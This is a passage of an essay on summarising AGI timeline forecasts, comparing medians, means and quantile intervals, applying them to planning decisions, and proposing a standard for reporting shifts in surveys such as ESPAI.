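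Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the level they most often chose as most likely changed from "decade" to "century". The public barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The increases are slightly more notable than they look, because AI had nine fewer months to reach any given level by 2040.

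## Which statistic suits which purpose, and how to report a shift

The best statistic for a forecast depends on how the forecast will be used. Even someone who only has to name one year needs to know how error will be measured, because different measures favor different years.

### Naming one year

The invented forecaster with seven possible years has a most likely year of 2030, a median of 2035 and a mean of 2045. Suppose her probabilities are right and she must name one year. The table shows how well each of these three years would do as her answer.

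| Year she names | Chance of being exactly right | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 (most likely year) | 25% | 15.5 years | 659 |
| 2035 (median) | 15% | 14.0 years | 534 |
| 2045 (mean) | 0% | 15.5 years | 433 |

Each answer is best on one measure. The median has the smallest average error. Moving her answer one year later brings it one year closer to every arrival date after it and one year further from every date before it, so moving later reduces the average error until half of the probability lies before her answer. Squaring the errors makes large misses count for much more, so the 10% she gives to 2100 pulls the best answer later, to the mean.

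*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) criticizes the common practice of asking people for a point forecast without saying which statistic to report, then scoring it with whatever measure is available. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) recommends that whoever sets a forecasting task should state either the statistic or the scoring rule. A reporter who asks "What year do you expect AGI?" states neither, so two people with identical views could reasonably answer 2030 and 2045 by reporting different statistics.

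For planning, the median is the best target only if being a year late costs the same as being a year early. Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place when AGI arrives. Each year that the safeguard is ready too early costs E, and each year that it is late costs L. Moving the target date one year later saves E if AGI hasn't arrived by then and costs L if it has. The two balance when:

probability that AGI has arrived by the target date = E / (E + L)

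If being one year late is as bad as being nine years early, the government should aim for the 10% date, which is 2028 for this forecaster.

### Two forecasts with the same median

Many decisions have a fixed deadline, and for these the probability of AGI by that deadline matters more than any typical date. For example, two forecasts could both have a median 12 years away, but the probability of AGI within four years could be 5% in the narrow forecast and 20% in the wide one.

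A government that starts building a four-year safeguard today has a 5% chance of finishing it too late under the narrow forecast and a 20% chance under the wide one. A $10 million stopgap would prevent $100 million of harm if AGI arrived before the safeguard was finished. On average, the stopgap would prevent $5 million of harm under the narrow forecast and $20 million under the wide one, so it is worth buying only under the wide forecast.

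The wide forecast's higher early probability is mainly a reason to add a safeguard that can be ready sooner, and not necessarily a stronger reason to start this one now. Starting now instead of four years from now helps only if AGI arrives between the fourth and eighth years. If both forecasts are lognormal, the chance of that is 22% under the narrow forecast and 18% under the wide one.

In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord makes a similar point by imagining experts who disagree about whether a volcano could erupt within a year or only after ten or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes early, and earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes late. Ord's own forecast is close to the wide one. His median for transformative AI is 2038, 12 years after the interview, and his 80% interval runs from about three years to more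 than 100.

Other choices are the same under both forecasts. A research project that is useful only if AGI arrives after year 12 has a 50% chance of being useful under either one. But if the project produces benefits every year from year 12 until AGI arrives, its value also depends on how likely AGI is to arrive much later. With lognormal curves, the project would provide an average of about five years of benefits under the narrow forecast and 19 under the wide one.

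Ord once thought there wasn't enough time to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have a real impact. In his Forethought essay, he says this argument was weaker than he had thought. He gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the possibility of early arrival reduces a new book's expected value by roughly a fifth. In the interview with Wiblin, he says that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value this way and still be the better choice if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. This comparison requires his probability of arrival within five years, not his median.

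*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organization RAND, goes further and says that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 makes little operational difference. That may be true of policies that take a decade, but a two-year project begun at the start of 2026 would be finished in time for AGI in 2030 and not in 2027. The review suggests that governments tie some decisions to observable events instead of dates. For example, they could revise their plans when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own.

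### How much weight early arrival deserves

One reply to Ord's essay accepts that forecasts should be broad but argues that most people should still focus on early arrival. Its reasons are that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, that today's world is easier to plan for than the world of 2040, and that early AGI may be more dangerous. It also argues that work aimed at early arrival remains fairly useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AGI comes early.

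The disagreement is partly about arithmetic. If there is a one-in-five chance of AGI within five years, work that helps only in that case must do more than four times as much good there as later-focused work does if AGI comes later, to be the better choice. If the early-focused work is also half as useful as later-focused work when AGI comes late, it needs to do only more than twice as much good. For someone who gives early AGI a 50% chance, any advantage is enough, even if the early-focused work is useless when AGI comes late.

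Ord agrees that such work is more neglected and more concrete, and he thinks governments give far too little attention to early arrival. But he objects to telling everyone to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. According to Wiblin, Ord would prefer people to specialize so that someone is preparing for each plausible period. Neither side's argument depends on a median date. People using a forecast this way need the probability for each period and their own view of how much good they could do in it.

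### Proposals for summarizing a forecast

Adamczewski urges people not to reduce ESPAI to the year for a 50% chance. He would give two points on the combined curve, along with the spread of individual views. In his merged forecast for tasks and occupations, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts range from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. The two dates show how uncertain the combined forecast is, and the ranges show how much the experts disagree. (He admits that "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, since no one was asked about those two years.)

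He also offers shorter versions for people who need them. In one, full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. The shortest keeps only the claim that it is most likely to become feasible between those years. That leaves out too much, because readers can't tell that the experts see a one-in-five chance of it happening before 2048.

Adamczewski adds that you can round 2048 to 2050 and 2103 to 2100 without losing anything of value. This is reasonable for a single survey, but it can distort a comparison between surveys. If rounded to the nearest decade, HLMI's 10% dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys (2029 and 2027) would both become 2030, and the shift in the median would shrink from 13 years to 10.

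Ord objects to reporting a single year mostly because of how people interpret it. When he wrote his Forethought essay, Kokotajlo's median was four years away. Ord thinks almost everyone would take "four years" to mean something like three to five, although Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of AGI within one year and a 10% chance that it was more than 25 years away. Readers also treat a named year as a deadline and complain once it passes. Ord expects some of this when 2027 comes, because so many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction.

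Ord also thinks single numbers create disagreements that aren't real. Some people emphasize the next few years because AGI would matter so much if it came then, while others emphasize later decades because they consider them more likely. Ord believes both claims, and suggests an 80% interval as a decent way to show which dates a forecaster finds credible.

In the interview with Wiblin, Ord says the best single summary of when AGI will arrive is "We don't know", and he warns officials not to treat this as permission to assume whatever date they like. The summary is honest but useless for tracking opinion, because he could give the same answer before and after a large update.

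When Eli Lifland compiled a history of his own and Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts for *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he used medians because he had the most past data for them. No one can measure how an interval has moved if the forecaster never recorded the earlier one.

Even so, some of the medians in that history are guesses. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which Lifland tentatively converts to a median of 2070. By early 2020, Kokotajlo had raised that chance to 40%, which Lifland converts to a median of 2050. So a recorded rise of ten percentage points appears on the graph as a 20-year shift. The milestones also vary. The entry for November 2020 comes from a forecast of a "point of no return", and the one for November 2023 from a forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs.

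Researchers still have good reason to report one headline number. Adamczewski expects a single result to spread furthest and be remembered, whatever else they publish. If so, they should choose it carefully, and a median is sensible because it resists outliers. People who ask a simple question may also find a range evasive. Ordinary readers can understand ranges, though. American colleges publish the range of SAT scores for the middle half of their new students, and teenagers use it to decide where to apply.

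### Which summaries show a shift

A two-point summary doesn't always show a shift better than a median, and an interval can fail to show one at all. The table compares two updates. In the first, the invented forecaster with seven possible years moves the 15% probability she had placed on 2040 to 2030. In the second, someone switches from the narrow lognormal forecast to the wide one.

| Summary | Moving 15% from 2040 to 2030 | Switching from narrow to wide |
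|---|---|---|
| Median date | 5 years earlier | No change |
| 20% and 80% dates | No change | 3 years earlier and 15 years later |
| 10% and 90% dates | No change | 3 years earlier and 36 years later |

The median doesn't show the increase in uncertainty, and neither pair of dates shows the change in the middle of the forecast. Detecting both kinds of update requires at least three points.

Real forecasts have this problem too. The median on Metaculus's harder AGI question moved little between February 2025 and October 2026, but the 25% date moved later and the 75% date moved a year and a half earlier. Reporting those two dates lets a reader see that the crowd's range narrowed from both ends.

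An 80% interval also depends on the 10% and 90% dates, which are the least certain parts of the curve. Ord could say only that Kokotajlo's 90% date was after 2050, so even a shift of several years at that end might not show up. ESPAI's fitted curves have their largest errors at those two points, so the 20% and 80% dates are probably slightly more reliable for comparing surveys. But a 10% date is more useful to someone deciding whether to prepare for very early AGI.

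The direction of a shift can depend on the statistic, so a report that gives only the direction should still name the statistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* rates specific timeline predictions as low in robustness but the shift towards earlier dates as high. Its ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurate the forecasts are. Medians have consistently moved earlier over the past several years. But between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, ESPAI's 10% dates moved slightly later while its medians moved earlier.

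### A standard for reporting a shift

A report of a shift should give the same statistics for the same milestone at both times. It should include at least:

- an early, a middle and a late quantile date
- the probability of AGI by one fixed calendar date
- the pooling rule, if the forecast combines several people's views
- any condition, with its probability if the forecasters gave one
- the spread between forecasters

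The report's writer should choose the fixed date in advance and for its relevance to a decision, as with the horizon of a restricted mean. If a figure is missing, the report should say so, because readers may otherwise assume that the rest of the forecast shifted along with the median.

The table applies the standard to the HLMI forecasts from the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys. "Missing" means neither Grace and colleagues nor Adamczewski gives the figure.

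| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 2029 | 2027 | 2 years earlier |
| 50% date | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| 80% date | Missing | 2110 | Unknown |
| Chance of HLMI by 2027 | Missing, but below 10% | 10% | Up by an unknown amount |
| Pooling rule | Mean pooling of fitted gamma curves | Mean pooling of fitted gamma curves | None |
| Condition | No major disruption to science | No major disruption to science | None |
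| Probability of the condition | Missing | Missing | Unknown |
| Spread between researchers | Missing | 4% to 75% for the chance within 20 years | Unknown |
| Number of answers | 461 | 1,714 | Nearly four times as many |

The spread covers the 15th to 85th percentiles of the raw answers from researchers who gave probabilities. For 2022, the table uses the recalculated 50% date instead of the 36.6-year wait that AI Impacts first reported, so that a change in data cleaning doesn't count as a change of opinion.

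Most of the gaps are in the 2022 column. Grace and colleagues drew both average curves on one graph, from which a reader could estimate the missing 80% date and the chance by 2027, but published numbers would be better. Future surveys should be easier to report in full, because Adamczewski has released his code and AI Impacts plans to use it.

A short news report could put the available figures like this:

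> The average forecast of AI researchers now gives a 10% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A year ago, those dates were 2029 and 2060. Both forecasts assume that nothing seriously disrupts science, and the researchers disagree widely. The survey team has not published dates for probabilities above 50% for both survey years.

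If there is room for only one number, the percentage fall in the expected wait is better than "13 years sooner". In his Forethought essay, Ord says researchers' timelines became about 30% shorter in a single year, which is close to right for both the 10% and the 50% dates. A single percentage would mislead for a survey in which the early and middle waits shrank by very different proportions.
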